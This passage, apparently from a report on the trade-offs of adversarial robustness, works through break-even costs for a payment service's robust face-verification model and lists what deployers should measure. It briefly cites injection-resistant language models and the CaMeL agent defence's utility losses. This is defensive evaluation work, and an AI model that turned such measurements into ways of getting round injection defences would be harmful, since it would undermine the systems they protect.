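| 0.001% | 3,190 |
| 0.01% | 319 |
| 0.1% | 32 |
| 0.5% | 6.3 |
| 1% | 3.2 |

An audit can easily confirm the first decision. At k = 1 the break-even share is 3.1%, and about 100 checks that find no attack would rule out a share that high. At k = 500 the break-even share is 0.0064%, so the payment service would need about 47,000 such checks to show that it could safely use the standard model.

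For the payment service, the most important unknown is the kind of attack it faces. The 75.3% applies to small perturbations, not to deepfakes like those in the tax fraud. If robust training doesn't help against any of the criminals' methods, the robust model only turns away more honest customers. But because k · ρ is so large, the robust model would be justified if about 1.3% of the attacks were of the kind the training resists.

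The service should also compare the robust model with protection outside the model. Suppose that accepting payments only from registered phones would stop 99% of attacks, reducing ρ to 0.005%. The standard model would then cost about $65,000 per million verifications and the robust one about $70,000. Registration with the standard model would cost about $616,000 less per million verifications than the robust model alone, so it would be worthwhile if the inconvenience to customers cost less than about 62 cents per verification.

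### What to measure and report

A deployer needs the clean accuracy of the defended model and of an undefended baseline on the same data. Ideally, the deployer uses two baselines, one with the same architecture as the defended model and the other the best standard model available. If the payment service could have used a standard model with 99.5% clean accuracy, the loss in clean accuracy would be 5.9 points instead of 2.4, and the break-even product would rise from 0.032 to 0.078.

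A sample of the extra errors is also worth reading. *SecOPD* did this for a language model trained to resist injections, which was marked wrong on 46 mathematics questions that the undefended model answered correctly. Only four were reasoning errors. In 12 others, the answer was right but the marking program rejected its format or failed to extract it.

Anyone reporting robust accuracy needs to specify the attack and its budget, and the adaptive attack should target the whole system, including any filters. For an agent, the equivalent is to report attack success along with benign utility and utility under attack. Raff and colleagues want researchers to design benchmarks around threat models closer to real use. A deployer can start by testing its system against the attacks found in its own audits.

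Teams need to measure false positives on real traffic and break them down by user group. If the robust face model's 2.4-point loss fell entirely on a tenth of the customers, the service would turn away an additional 24% of that group. For an agent, the useful groups may be types of task. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 55% of travel tasks, the same as the undefended agent, but only 24% of Slack tasks, compared with the undefended agent's 95%.

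Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, should include the time taken by every filter and extra model. The robust network in the worked example has more than three times as many layers as the standard one and is 1.6 times as wide, so it needs very roughly nine times the computation per image. This may matter more on a phone than in a data centre.

A company that repeats adversarial training every quarter, at eight times the computation of standard training, would use as much computation in a year as 32 standard training runs of the same network. It also has to test the clean and robust accuracy of each new version, because the old version's results don't carry over.
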